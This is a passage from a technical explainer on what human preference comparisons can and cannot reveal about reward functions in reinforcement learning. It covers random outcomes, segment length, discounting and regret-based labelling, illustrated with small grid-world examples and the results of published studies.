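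One such change replaces each objective's score with twice the average score minus the original. With two objectives, this swaps their scores. With speed, safety and comfort, it turns an advantage of (3, 0, 0) into (−1, 2, 2). Both lists add up to 3 and have the same spread, so we can't tell from the labeller's answers whether the first trajectory is much faster, or slightly slower but safer and more comfortable.

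This affects anyone who wants to choose a trade-off after learning the scores. The usual method is to give the objectives weights that sum to 1 and train a policy on the weighted sum. Equal weights are safe, because the answers determine the total. But if an engineer puts all the weight on "speed" in the altered scores, the agent will optimise the true objectives with weights of −1/3 on speed and 2/3 each on safety and comfort, so training will penalise it for going fast.

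Drago and colleagues show that such reversals are limited when the chosen weights are close to equal, provided that the learner has not set κ too low. The resulting policy is then Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. With two objectives, this holds for all positive weights, although the engineer may not get the trade-off requested. If the learner has set κ too high, a request for weights of 0.7 and 0.3 might produce the trade-off for 0.6 and 0.4, and the most extreme trade-offs become unavailable. With three objectives and extreme weights, another policy may be better on all three, but their bound implies that it can't be better on all of them by more than a quarter of the largest range that any objective has across policies.

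They illustrated the difference on a 5 × 5 grid, using ten runs of 5,000 simulated comparisons each. With two objectives, reaching a target square and reaching the top row, the learned scores closely matched the true ones after they aligned the labels and allowed for added constants. When they added a third objective, avoiding obstacles, part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the scores for the other two, and the target square earned a positive score under "reach the top row". The simulated labeller followed their model exactly and the learner had the correct κ, so these errors are consistent with the rotations that the theorem allows.

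## Why is the order of trajectories not enough when outcomes are random?

In the task with three exits, noiseless answers couldn't show whether the best exit was worth 3 or 100. The agent should take that exit either way, so not knowing its exact value does no harm. The same is true in every environment where actions have predictable outcomes, but exact values can matter when an action may lead to either a gain or a loss by chance.

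### When each action has one possible outcome

In a deterministic environment, an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state. Take any state s that the agent can reach, and fix one opening stretch of n steps that leads there from a start state. Among the complete runs that share this opening, each has a return of

G(opening) + γⁿ · G(continuation)

The first term is the same for all of these runs and γⁿ is positive, so the run with the better continuation ranks higher. The ranking of complete runs therefore also ranks every possible continuation from s.

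When outcomes aren't random, the agent can produce any of these continuations by picking the right actions. A randomised policy averages over continuations, so it can't beat the best one. An action is therefore optimal in s exactly when one of the top-ranked continuations begins with it.

This works even for states that the best policy never visits. Suppose A, in the two-route task, had a second exit worth 1.5. The two runs through A would then return 0.9 and 1.35, both below the right route's 1.8. But comparing them with each other shows which exit an agent should take if it ends up in A.

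The argument applies only to comparisons of complete runs, because Knox and colleagues show that comparing segments of one fixed length can fail even in a deterministic environment.

### A safe action and a gamble

Knox and colleagues also give a counterexample with random outcomes. The agent makes one choice, and then the run ends. The safe action earns 0. The risky action leads to a win or a loss of 10, with equal chance.

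| | Win worth 11 | Win worth 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Return after a win | 11 | 9 |
| Return after the safe action | 0 | 0 |
| Return after a loss | −10 | −10 |
| Expected return of the risky action | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Best action | risky | safe |

A noiseless labeller ranks the runs as win, safe, loss in both cases, but the best action differs between them, so no algorithm can work it out from the ranking alone. Any positive value for the win would give the same ranking. If the win were worth 1,000, an agent that played safe would miss out on an average of 495 per run.

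The earlier argument breaks down because the agent can no longer pick a continuation. It can only pick an action, which leads to a distribution of trajectories, and a ranking of single trajectories doesn't determine how distributions rank. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) therefore orders trajectories from the same start state by return in the deterministic case, and distributions of trajectories by expected return in the random case. In its example, success ranks above idling and idling above a crash, while a mixture of success and crash ranks between success and idling. If the crash were bad enough, the mixture would rank below idling, even though the order of the three single trajectories would stay the same.

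A learning algorithm will still output some reward for the win. Suppose it fits the Bradley-Terry model to noiseless answers by gradient descent, starting from equal scores and seeing each pair equally often. By symmetry, the safe run's score stays halfway between the other two, so the learned reward makes the two actions equally good whatever the win's true reward is. If the data set contains more comparisons of wins with safe runs than of safe runs with losses, the fit makes the gap above the safe run larger than the gap below it and the agent gambles, so its choice depends on which pairs the engineer happened to show.

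Sometimes the order is enough. If the safe action earned 20, it would beat both outcomes of the gamble, so the agent should choose it at any odds.

Repeating the gamble can also help. Suppose the agent plays twice, without discounting. A run with one win and one loss returns 1 if the win is worth 11 and −1 if it is worth 9, while playing safe twice returns 0. A noiseless labeller's choice between these two runs reveals whether the gamble is worth taking. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) uses a more general form of this idea. It notes that researchers commonly require choices between lotteries to identify preferences, but that an infinite trajectory can replace a lottery because the share of time spent in each state works like a probability. People then only need to choose the better option more often than not. The counterexample rules out repetition by ending the run after one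 gamble.

The situations an agent meets can also be random. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give the example of a developer choosing between language models. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while model B makes small improvements worth 0.2 each on two other prompts. Model B gives the better response on two of the three prompts, but model A is far better overall. They prove that no algorithm given only which response is better can always select the best available model.

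Whitfill and Slocum's theorem depends on the available models being limited. If one model could give the best response to every prompt, the order of the responses would be enough to find it. In practice, training seems to involve trade-offs. When they tracked 100 validation examples through a standard preference-training run, the overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts ended higher than it started.

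### What noise adds and what it costs

A Bradley-Terry labeller occasionally prefers the safe run to a win, and does so more often if the win is worth less. With β = 1, this happens about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. With unlimited answers, we could therefore tell the two reward functions apart.

A realistic number of comparisons would not reliably show whether a win is worth 11 or 9. Suppose labellers compare a win with the safe run 10,000 times. The chance that they never prefer the safe run is 85% if the win is worth 11 and 29% if it is worth 9, so that result is only weak evidence for 11. It takes about 50,000 comparisons of this pair to reduce the chance of a wrong conclusion to about 5% in either case, whereas Christiano and colleagues used about 700 comparisons to teach a simulated robot a whole task. The other pairs don't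 help to separate 11 from 9, because the gap between safe and loss is 10 under both reward functions, and a labeller would prefer a loss to a win less than once in 100 million comparisons.

A less reliable labeller would settle the question much faster. With β = 0.1, the labeller prefers the win 75% of the time if it is worth 11 and 71% if it is worth 9. About 1,400 comparisons would be enough for the same 5% chance of error, if the analyst knows β.

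If β is unknown, the analyst can compare two error rates instead, though measuring both takes even more data. Since the win and the loss are equally likely, the gamble is worth taking exactly when the win beats the safe run by more than the safe run beats the loss. In that case, the labeller mixes up the win and the safe run less often than the safe run and the loss. With β = 1, the labeller mixes up the safe run and the loss about once in 22,000 comparisons, which lies between the two rates for the win.

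In general, the number of comparisons needed to observe such mistakes grows exponentially with the gap. The title of *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) refers to this kind of growth. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and R_max is the largest possible reward.

Whitfill and Slocum doubt that real choice rates measure importance. People would almost always prefer a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with one, and accurate health information to dangerous advice. Both rates are close to 100%, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. Real data sets also usually contain only one comparison of each pair, which is far too few to estimate a rate.

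They tested this by asking labellers how much they would pay for one response rather than another, and collected more than 25,000 judgments. A model trained on the stated payments predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. This suggests that choices omit a lot of information about strength of preference. However, the payments were hypothetical, and a difference in scale might explain part of the result, because a Bradley-Terry model fitted to choices won't necessarily use the same units as the payments.

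Knox and colleagues used simulations to test the problem that random outcomes cause. They generated 5 × 5 grids in which each step gave a reward of −1, one safe cell ended the run with a reward of 50, and one or more risky cells ended it with a win or a loss, each equally likely. For each setting, they used ten environments and 3,000 pairs of three-step segments. Simulated labellers compared the segments by partial return, either without noise or with Bradley-Terry noise. The table gives the share of environments in which the learned reward led to a nearly optimal policy.

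| Win / loss | Average | Noiseless labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −50 | −24.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 / −1 | 49.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 / −50 | 475 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 / −1,000 | −450 | 0% | 100% |

The order was enough in the 1 / −50 setting because the safe cell is better than both outcomes of the gamble. In the 100 / −1 setting, the gamble's average is within 1 of the safe reward, so either choice is nearly optimal. In the other two settings, a win is better than the safe cell and a loss is worse, so the right choice depends on the sizes of the rewards. Noiseless labels failed in every environment in both of these settings, and noisy labels fixed the problem in only one. It is unclear why, because with gaps of 50 or more a labeller would practically never misjudge a win or a loss.

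### Judging the outcome or the decision

Someone who sees a person win the lottery might approve of the result or disapprove of buying the ticket. Partial return measures only the result, so it can favour a bad decision that turned out well. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge segments by regret, which measures how far the decisions fell short of optimal ones.

In the counterexample, a noiseless labeller who judges decisions gives different answers for the two reward functions. If the win is worth 11, gambling is the right decision, so the labeller rates a win and a loss equally and prefers both to the safe run. If the win is worth 9, the labeller prefers the safe run to both.

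This works only if the measure of regret corrects for luck. Knox and colleagues first define regret for deterministic environments, as the best expected return from the start of a segment minus the sum of the segment's rewards and the best expected return from the state where it ends. When outcomes are random, this difference also reflects good and bad luck. Their general version removes the luck by replacing the actual result of each action with its expected result.

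| Run | Uncorrected, win worth 11 | Uncorrected, win worth 9 | Corrected, win worth 11 | Corrected, win worth 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | −10.5 | −9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safe | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Loss | 10.5 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |

The uncorrected measure subtracts each run's return from the best expected return at its starting state. All three runs start in the same state, so a higher return always means lower regret. Since lower regret is better, the measure ranks the runs as win, safe, loss in both cases, just as partial return does. It also gives a win negative regret, as if the agent had done better than optimal.

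In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) treat the uncorrected measure, with its sign reversed, as a separate model of preference called "change-in-expected-return". They tested whether the wording of the question affects which model people follow. Participants compared paths on a grid where entering a tunnel moved a vehicle to another tunnel at random. Ten people answered "Which path do you prefer?", ten answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" and ten answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", a wording meant to draw attention to outcomes.

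Both special wordings made the answers fit the intended model slightly better, but neither effect was statistically significant. The wording about outcomes also shifted answers towards the regret model, and this unintended effect was significant. The experiment had too few participants to settle whether people judge luck or decisions, or how reliably an engineer can steer them.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answer, since one shows that winning a lottery is better than losing and the other shows that buying the ticket was a mistake. In the counterexample, noiseless judgments of decisions show whether the win is worth more or less than 10, but can't distinguish 11 from 1,000. That is enough to choose the right action at the current odds, but may not be enough if the odds change.

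Choices between gambles over complete trajectories, such as choosing between a certain safe run and an even chance of a win or a loss, would supply the missing information about how much better one trajectory is than another. Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.12 that such choices determine the reward up to positive scaling, potential shaping with the same Φ at every start state, and changes to unreachable transitions.

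## How do segment length and discounting change what can be recovered?

Comparing complete runs, or gambles over complete runs, doesn't show how a run's total reward is divided among its steps. Comparing shorter segments can, because the labeller judges part of a run without the later rewards that would have offset earlier ones. How much these comparisons reveal depends on the segment lengths and on how heavily the labeller discounts later rewards.

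### Segments of every length

Skalse and colleagues consider a Bradley-Terry labeller who compares all possible segments, whatever their length and wherever they begin.

**Theorem 3.8.** These comparisons determine the reward function except for the rewards of impossible transitions.

An impossible transition is one that the dynamics never produce, such as a step directly from A to B in the two-route task. The comparisons determine the reward for every other transition, including the step out of room C. No run from the start contains that step, but a segment can begin in C.

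Skalse and colleagues prove this by comparing each possible step with an empty segment, which is a single state with no action, so its partial return is 0. As with complete runs, the preference rate gives the gap between the two partial returns, which here is the reward for the step.

Comparing single steps can distinguish a reward function from a potential-shaped version of it. In the two-route task, the true reward for the first step is 0 on both routes, so a labeller comparing those two steps should pick each one half the time. The shaped reward assigns 9 to the step towards A and −4.5 to the step towards B. If it were correct, the labeller would pick the step towards B only about once in 730,000 answers. A handful of one-step comparisons would therefore separate these two reward functions, which comparisons of complete runs could never do.

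The proof's comparison seems hard to carry out with real people, because an empty segment is just a still picture and a labeller would have to say whether a movement is better or worse than that. In practice, researchers almost always show two clips of equal length, which reveal less about the reward function.

### Segments of equal length

Skalse and colleagues leave limits on segment length to future work, but the case of equal lengths takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose that labellers compare all possible segments of n steps, starting from every state, and that two reward functions predict the same answers. Let Δ be the difference between the two rewards for a step. The answers determine the difference in partial return between any two segments, so the discounted sum of Δ must equal the same constant k on every segment.

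Take any n + 1 consecutive steps. Steps 1 to n form one segment, and steps 2 to n + 1 form another:

Δ₁ + γΔ₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Δₙ = k

Δ₂ + γΔ₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Δₙ₊₁ = k

Multiplying the lower equation by γ and subtracting it from the upper one cancels everything in between:

Δ₁ = (1 − γ)k + γⁿΔₙ₊₁

If the task never ends, the same equation applies to step n + 1, then to step 2n + 1, and so on. Each substitution multiplies the remaining Δ by another γⁿ, so with discounting it shrinks towards zero and leaves

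Δ₁ = (1 − γ)k / (1 − γⁿ)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the starting step, so the two reward functions differ by the same constant on every step. In an endless task with discounting, comparing segments of equal length leaves only a constant shift undetermined, whereas comparing complete runs leaves about one free number per state.

Without discounting, the equation becomes Δ₁ = Δₙ₊₁, so comparing segments of length n can also fail to detect differences that repeat every n steps. Suppose a robot on a chessboard floor must move to a neighbouring square at every step, and one reward function gives 5 more than another for each step that leaves a white square and 5 less for each step that leaves a black one. The robot alternates between colours, so these differences cancel on every segment of even length. They would matter if the floor had one exit on a white square and another on a black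 one. From a white starting square, every route to the white exit has an even number of steps and earns the same total under both functions, while every route to the black exit earns 5 more under the first.

Three-step segments would expose this pattern, and so would letting the robot stand still, because a repeated step must have the same Δ each time. Discounting also exposes it in principle. But with γ = 0.99, the changes add only 0.05 to a two-step segment that starts on white and subtract 0.05 from one that starts on black. If the two segments should tie, the answers would instead split about 52.5% to 47.5%, and an engineer would need thousands of them to detect the difference reliably.

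A simple precaution is to use some pairs of segments with n steps and others with n + 1. If Δ sums to k on the shorter segments and k′ on the longer ones, then Δ₁ + γk = k′, because a longer segment is one step followed by a shorter one. Δ₁ is therefore the same constant for every step that has at least n more steps after it, with or without discounting.

### Runs that end and clips that share a start

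The argument for a constant shift relies on later steps. In the two-route task, every run ends after two steps, so segments with n = 2 are complete runs and there is no third step to put into the equation. Shaping is again undetectable, and two-step comparisons leave three free numbers, as before. One-step comparisons between all four steps leave only the constant.

Most tasks that end are less rigid than this. In a grid world, the agent can usually wander indefinitely before going to the goal. Every step that could be followed by endless wandering must then have the same Δ. With discounting, the final step into the goal must also have this Δ, because a segment can consist of n − 1 such steps followed by the final one. The only remaining ambiguity is a constant shift, which can be the most damaging kind of error in a task with a goal.

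The algebra also assumes that labellers compare segments that begin in different states, but in many data sets both clips begin in the same state. If people compared only single steps from a common state in the two-route task, the only different steps they could compare would be those towards A and B, which they would judge equally good. They would never compare the step from A, worth 1, with the step from B, worth 2, so their answers would not show which route is better. Comparisons of complete runs would show this. With very short clips, it is therefore important to pair clips that begin in different states.

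### When a constant shift matters

Adding a constant c to every reward is harmless not only when all runs have the same length but also when runs never end and γ is below 1, because every return then rises by c/(1 − γ). In an endless task the shift is in fact a case of potential shaping, with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state:

γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ = c

When a task can end, this potential isn't allowed, because Φ must be zero at terminal states. The constant then adds reward for every step the agent takes before the end. This is why the agent in Knox and colleagues' grid world avoids the goal when each step earns +1 instead of −1.

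The discount factor γ affects how large a shift can be before the agent stops finishing the task. Suppose that each ordinary step earns −1, the step into the goal earns 50, and the agent is next to the goal. If c is added to every reward, finishing earns 50 + c, while wandering forever earns (c − 1)/(1 − γ). The agent stops finishing once c exceeds about 6.7 with γ = 0.9, or about 1.05 with γ = 0.999.

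Shifting rewards down causes the opposite problem. Knox and colleagues use a delivery task in which a vehicle loses 1 for each move on an ordinary road, earns 50 at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. Both events end the run. Suppose the vehicle is next to a sheep and 11 moves from its destination. Under the true reward, driving on earns 40 and hitting the sheep earns −50. Subtracting 10 from every reward changes these totals to −70 and −60, so the vehicle does better by hitting the sheep and ending the run.

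Equal-length comparisons of ordinary moves don't reveal either problem, because all of these reward functions make the same moves better by the same amounts. They differ only in whether continuing is better than stopping.

### Fixing the constant

Knox and colleagues propose a fix they call imperfect: set the reward after a run ends to zero, and include segments that end early, padded with steps in which nothing more happens. To build pairs that include these segments, they took three-step segments that ended a run and moved each one forward in time by one or two steps.

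| Segment | True partial return | After adding c to each real step |
|---|---|---|
| Move, move, arrive | 48 | 48 + 3c |
| Move, arrive, nothing | 49 | 49 + 2c |
| Arrive, nothing, nothing | 50 | 50 + c |

All three segments have the same nominal length but contain different numbers of real steps. A labeller comparing the top two is in effect judging whether one extra move is worth making. Under the true reward, the shorter trip is better by 1, so a Bradley-Terry labeller prefers it 73% of the time. If a move earned +1 instead, the labeller would prefer the shorter trip 27% of the time.

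Pairs with early-ending segments made a large difference with human answers. Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 comparisons of delivery routes from people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They scored the learned behaviour on a scale where 0 is random movement and 1 is optimal. With only the 1,437 comparisons from their first round, which had no early-ending segments, a reward function fitted with the partial return model scored −12.7. Removing just the pairs with early endings from the full data gave −12.7 again. A score so far below random movement is consistent with a vehicle that never finishes and keeps losing reward as it moves. A reward function fitted to the same reduced data with their regret model scored 0.999, so the answers still contained enough information to learn the task when interpreted with a different model.

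The result was similar on 100 randomly generated delivery tasks with simulated labellers. Leaving out the early-ending segments made the partial return model worse but did not visibly affect the regret model.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues adopted the fix in their later experiments on influencing labellers. In the experiments on training and question wording, 72 of the 500 pairs combined a full three-step segment with one that ended early. But when they trained people to judge by partial return and then fitted a reward function on the same assumption, the learned behaviour was still comparatively poor. Early-ending pairs seem necessary for the partial return model to work in this task, but they don't guarantee that it will.

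Knox and colleagues list two weaknesses of their fix, which sets the reward after the end to zero. It adds information that isn't in the labeller's answers, and it assumes that the labeller thinks of the time after the end as worth nothing, which may be false. A labeller who expects the vehicle to start another profitable delivery might prefer a quick finish for that reason, and the learner would then overestimate the penalty for each move.

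Other methods also choose a constant, but less explicitly. Christiano and colleagues set the average reward to zero. Knox and colleagues cite other methods that restrict rewards to a fixed range or penalise large ones. These choices narrow down the fitted reward function, but none uses evidence about whether the labeller wants the run to continue. If a task has a goal and most moves are ordinary, setting the average to zero could easily give an ordinary move a slightly positive or slightly negative reward. Knox and colleagues ask researchers who use other means to make all runs the same length to explain how this biases the set of optimal policies.

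### Noiseless answers about short segments

Knox and colleagues show that even when some segments end early, noiseless comparisons by partial return can fail to identify the best action. For any fixed segment length, there is a deterministic task where this happens. In that task, the agent chooses between ending the run at once, with a large penalty, and taking a detour one step longer than the segments.

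Suppose that labellers compare two-step segments. The immediate exit costs 10, and the detour takes three ordinary steps, which all cost the same.

| | Ordinary step costs 3 | Ordinary step costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Last step of the detour, then nothing | −3 | −4 |
| Two ordinary steps | −6 | −8 |
| Immediate exit, then nothing | −10 | −10 |
| Ordinary step, then exit | −13 | −14 |
| Whole detour | −9 | −12 |
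| Best choice | detour | immediate exit |

The four kinds of two-step segment have the same order in both columns, so a noiseless labeller gives the same answers for both. The right decision depends on how the exit compares with the whole detour, which is longer than two steps. Three-step segments would be enough to determine the right decision here, but not in the same construction with a four-step detour.

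Bradley-Terry noise helps because it reveals the size of the gaps. The labeller would prefer two ordinary steps to the exit 98% of the time if each step has a reward of −3, and 88% of the time if each has a reward of −4. The early-ending segments are still needed. Without them, a shift of −20 would fit equally well and would give the detour a total reward of −69 and the exit −30, although the detour is actually the better choice.

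This failure can occur even when outcomes are predictable. In that case, a ranking of complete runs is always enough to find the best action, but a ranking of short segments cut from those runs may not be. Comparing short segments can therefore reveal more about individual steps but less about which plan is best, at least when the answers contain no noise.

### How long should segments be?

Knox and colleagues tested segment length on 30 randomly generated delivery tasks. They used segments of 1 to 20 steps and data sets of 3 to 3,000 pairs, and counted how often the learned reward function led to nearly optimal behaviour. For each size of data set, they used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the ranking by performance matched the ranking by length. τ is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and averages 0 if they are unrelated.

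| Simulated labeller and learner | Noise | Average τ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | none | 0.80 | 0.016 |
| Partial return | Bradley-Terry | 0.51 | 0.016 |
| Regret | none | 0.25 | 0.219 |
| Regret | Bradley-Terry | 0.47 | 0.016 |

Longer segments helped the partial return model most when the answers had no noise, as the detour example would suggest. The statistic measures how consistently performance rose with length, but not how much it rose. Knox and colleagues judged from their plots that the improvement was large for noiseless partial return, smaller for noisy partial return, and minor for noisy regret.

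The experiment kept the number of pairs fixed, so longer segments also gave the learner more steps to learn from. A labeller watches 120,000 steps when comparing 3,000 pairs of 20-step segments, but only 6,000 when comparing 3,000 pairs of single steps. Longer stretches of random moves are also more likely to reach the end of a run, which probably made a constant shift in the reward easier to detect. The results therefore don't show that an engineer with a fixed amount of labelling time should choose long segments.

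Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, fix the total number of steps that labellers watch. Their algorithm trains a policy directly from comparisons of segments, which may begin in different states, without fitting a reward function. They assume that a labeller judges a segment of L steps by its discounted rewards plus a guess about how well the current policy would do from the last step onwards. The guess can be wrong by up to ν. If labellers watch N steps in total, then with probability 1 − δ the error in the estimated value of the policy is at most

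[1/(1 − γ)] · √(L·log(2/δ)/N) + γᴸ⁻¹ν

Longer segments increase the left-hand term, because the same number of steps gives fewer segments to average over. But they reduce the right-hand term, because the labeller's guess concerns a more distant future, which is discounted more. For example, with γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ν = 1, the bound is lowest for segments of about 15 steps if labellers watch 10,000 steps in total, and about 29 steps if they watch 100,000.

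Assmus and colleagues found the same pattern in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They tried segments of 5 to 40 steps with six budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest, and averaged over 4,000 training runs with different random seeds. The best length rose steadily with the budget. On three simulated robots, they also compared their method with methods that compare complete runs, giving each the same viewing budget. At least one of their segment lengths beat all the rival methods on the longest tasks. The rival methods also used different training algorithms, so the gain may not come from the segments alone.

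These results concern how accurately a limited number of answers measures a policy's value, not which reward functions the answers could separate. A simulated labeller that also estimates the rewards after the clip gives different information from one that adds up only the rewards in the clip. Assmus and colleagues also left out robots whose runs often end early, and adding a constant to the reward would matter in those tasks. When fitting a reward function, the sensible compromise is probably a mixture of clip lengths that includes some early endings. A limited number of answers then still covers many situations, and the constant doesn't have to be set by convention.

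### An unknown discount rate

So far we have assumed that the learner knows the discount rate γ. Knox and colleagues point out that one-step comparisons contain no information about it, because a single step's partial return is its reward, whatever γ is. A learner could recover every reward from such comparisons and still not know whether the person would accept a small loss now for a larger gain later.

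Comparisons of two-step segments can reveal the discount factor γ. Suppose one-step comparisons have shown that three steps have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, up to an added constant. The labeller now compares "0, then 2" with "1, then 0". The difference in partial return is 2γ − 1, so the labeller prefers the delayed reward 69% of the time if γ is 0.9 and 50% of the time if γ is 0.5. The unknown constant cancels because both segments have two steps.

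Comparisons of complete runs may not reveal γ even if the runs are long. In the two-route task, the true rewards of 1 and 2 for the final steps give returns of 0.9 and 1.8 at γ = 0.9. Final rewards of 1.8 and 3.6 give the same returns at γ = 0.5. Each step in this task always comes at the same point in a run, so a learner can't tell a small reward with light discounting from a larger reward with heavy discounting. If the agent could reach the same step at different times, comparing those runs would help to distinguish the two possibilities.

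Either combination leads to the right decision if the engineer trains the agent with the discount rate used to fit the reward function. With a different rate, a shaped reward function that previously led to the right decision can lead to the wrong one. The shaped rewards in the two-route task are 9 and −9 on the left, and −4.5 and 7 on the right.

| Discount rate | True returns, left and right | Shaped returns, left and right |
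|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 and 1.8 | 0.9 and 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.0 | 4.5 and −1.0 |

At γ = 0.5, the true reward still favours the right route, but the shaped reward strongly favours the left. The early gain of 9 on the left outweighs the later loss of 9 because the agent counts the loss at only half its size. The reversal occurs at any γ below about 0.84.

The general reason is easy to see if we split the added reward. When someone applies shaping for a discount rate γ₁ and then trains an agent with γ₂,

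γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is correct shaping for γ₂, which doesn't change any decisions. The rest is a bonus for entering s′, which can change decisions. In the example, the agent gets 0.4 × 10 = 4 for entering A and 0.4 × (−5) = −2 for entering B. Adding these bonuses to the true returns of 0.5 and 1.0 gives the 4.5 and −1.0 in the table. Comparisons of complete runs don't limit Φ in the states between start and end, so even a small mismatch in the discount rate can cause an error of any size.

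Reward functions are often fitted with one discount rate and then used with another. Knox and colleagues fitted theirs to undiscounted partial returns, then computed policies with γ = 0.999, because a policy that never finishes would otherwise have an infinitely negative return. They chose a rate close to 1 so that it would have little effect on good policies. Their short segments also offer some protection, because comparing segments from every state rules out most shaping and so leaves no large Φ that the mismatch could turn into a bonus. The agent may still be too patient or too impatient, as it would be with the true reward and the wrong discount rate.

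People may also discount in a way that no single γ describes. Under hyperbolic discounting, for example, a reward t steps away might count for 1/(1 + t) of its value, so the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The proportional drop shrinks with each step, whereas exponential discounting multiplies by the same γ every time. Skalse and Abate prove that, in inverse reinforcement learning, the behaviour of people who discount non-exponentially generally doesn't determine enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. Their result concerns demonstrations and doesn't carry over directly to comparisons.

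For comparisons, non-exponential discounting can even remove some ambiguity, as long as the learner knows its form. Suppose a labeller discounts hyperbolically and compares only the two original routes. Changing the rewards by 5 and then −10 on the left route, and by −2.5 and then 5 on the right, would not affect the labeller's answers, because the second change on each route counts half and cancels the first. If the agent can wait one step before setting off, the weights on those two steps become 1/2 and 1/3, so the same changes lower the left route's return by 0.83 and raise the right route's by 0.42. Comparing the two delayed routes would reveal the changes. With exponential discounting, waiting would multiply both changes by the same factor, so they would still cancel. A learner that wrongly assumed exponential discounting would attribute the labeller's changing trade-offs to the rewards,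 and more answers would not correct the mistake.

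## What if people judge the decisions rather than the rewards in a segment?

In a grid world where every step gives a reward of −1, two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it have the same partial return, −2. A labeller who adds up rewards would pick each segment half the time. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the segment that moves towards the goal. Their regret model predicts this preference because it scores a segment by how much worse its decisions are than the best ones available.

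### How regret scores a segment

The model uses two quantities. V\*(s) is the best expected return an agent can get from state s, and Q\*(s,a) is its expected return if it takes action a there and acts optimally afterwards. The difference A\*(s,a) = Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s) is the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. The regret of a segment is minus the sum of its optimal advantages:

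regret = [V\*(s₀) − Q\*(s₀,a₀)] + [V\*(s₁) − Q\*(s₁,a₁)] + …

With discounting, each later term also shrinks by a factor of γ per step. The probability of preferring segment A to segment B is the logistic function of regret(B) − regret(A).

In the grid world, a step away from the goal has a regret of 2, because the agent loses 1 by taking it and 1 by coming back. Two such steps have a regret of 4 and two steps towards the goal have a regret of 0, so the labeller prefers the steps towards the goal 98% of the time.

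When every action has only one possible outcome, the terms in the middle cancel and leave the simpler measure described earlier (here without discounting):

regret = V\*(start) − [partial return + V\*(end)]

Regret therefore accounts for where a segment begins and ends, which partial return ignores. Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car drives towards the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, the car starts in danger of crashing and escapes with a scrape. Suppose that the scrape gives a reward of −5 and that the crash, which the driver can no longer avoid, will give a reward of −100.

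| | Heads for the wall | Escapes with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Best return from the start | 0 | −5 |
| Partial return | 0 | −5 |
| Best return from the end | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

Partial return favours the car that is about to crash, because the crash happens after the clip ends. Regret favours the car that escapes.

The two models agree if both segments begin in the same state and run to a terminal state, and no outcome is random. V\*(end) is then 0 and V\*(start) is the same for both segments, so the segment with the higher return has the lower regret, and the difference in regret is as large as the difference in return.

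### Why these answers determine the best policies

Knox and colleagues prove that their regret model is identifiable, by which they mean that unlimited comparisons of all segments of a given length determine the set of optimal policies. The proof requires only that the labeller picks the segment with lower regret more than half the time, and picks each equally often when the regrets are equal.

The majority answers then rank all the segments by regret. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every action in the segment is optimal, so the top-ranked segments are those with only optimal actions. Every optimal action appears in at least one of them, since a segment can start in any state with any action that is optimal there and continue optimally. The top-ranked segments therefore show all the optimal actions in each state, and a policy is optimal exactly when it chooses only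 these actions. Any reward function and discount rate that fit the answers perfectly must produce the same ranking, and so the same optimal policies.

The proof uses only the order of the regrets, so it holds with or without noise, and when outcomes are random or the discount rate is unknown. Adding a constant to every reward isn't a problem either, because a constant that changes which actions are best also changes the labeller's answers.

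However, these answers give much less information about the reward function. In the two-route task, the only mistake is to go left at the start, which has a regret of 0.9. A labeller who judges by regret is indifferent between the final steps from A and from B, although one earns 1 and the other 2. The shaped rewards of 9 and −9 on the left and −4.5 and 7 on the right give the same regrets, so no comparison by regret can rule them out, although one-step comparisons by partial return could.

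*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind for agents that also earn a bonus for varying their actions. In this setting, all reward functions with the same optimal policy differ only by shaping, and regret is the same under all of them. Comparing segments by regret therefore reveals the best policy but not the individual rewards, whereas comparing short segments by partial return can do the reverse.

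The proof is short because the labeller has already done the planning. To rank segments by regret, a person must recognise optimal behaviour, which Knox and colleagues note is less realistic where people have less expertise. If a labeller wrongly believes an alley is a dead end, they will mark turning into it as a mistake, and the learned policy will avoid the alley even if it is the fastest route. A labeller who judged by partial return would only need to recognise what is good or bad within each segment, and the algorithm could discover the shortcut itself.

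Fitting a reward function is also harder. Regret depends on V\* and Q\*, which change whenever the algorithm adjusts the reward function, so an exact method would have to solve the task again after every adjustment. Knox and colleagues instead prepare a set of policies in advance and record what each one is expected to encounter from each state. They can then quickly estimate how well each policy would do under a new reward function, and use roughly the best of them in place of the optimal policy. This is still slower than fitting partial returns, and choosing suitable policies may be difficult in complex tasks.

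### How people judged delivery routes

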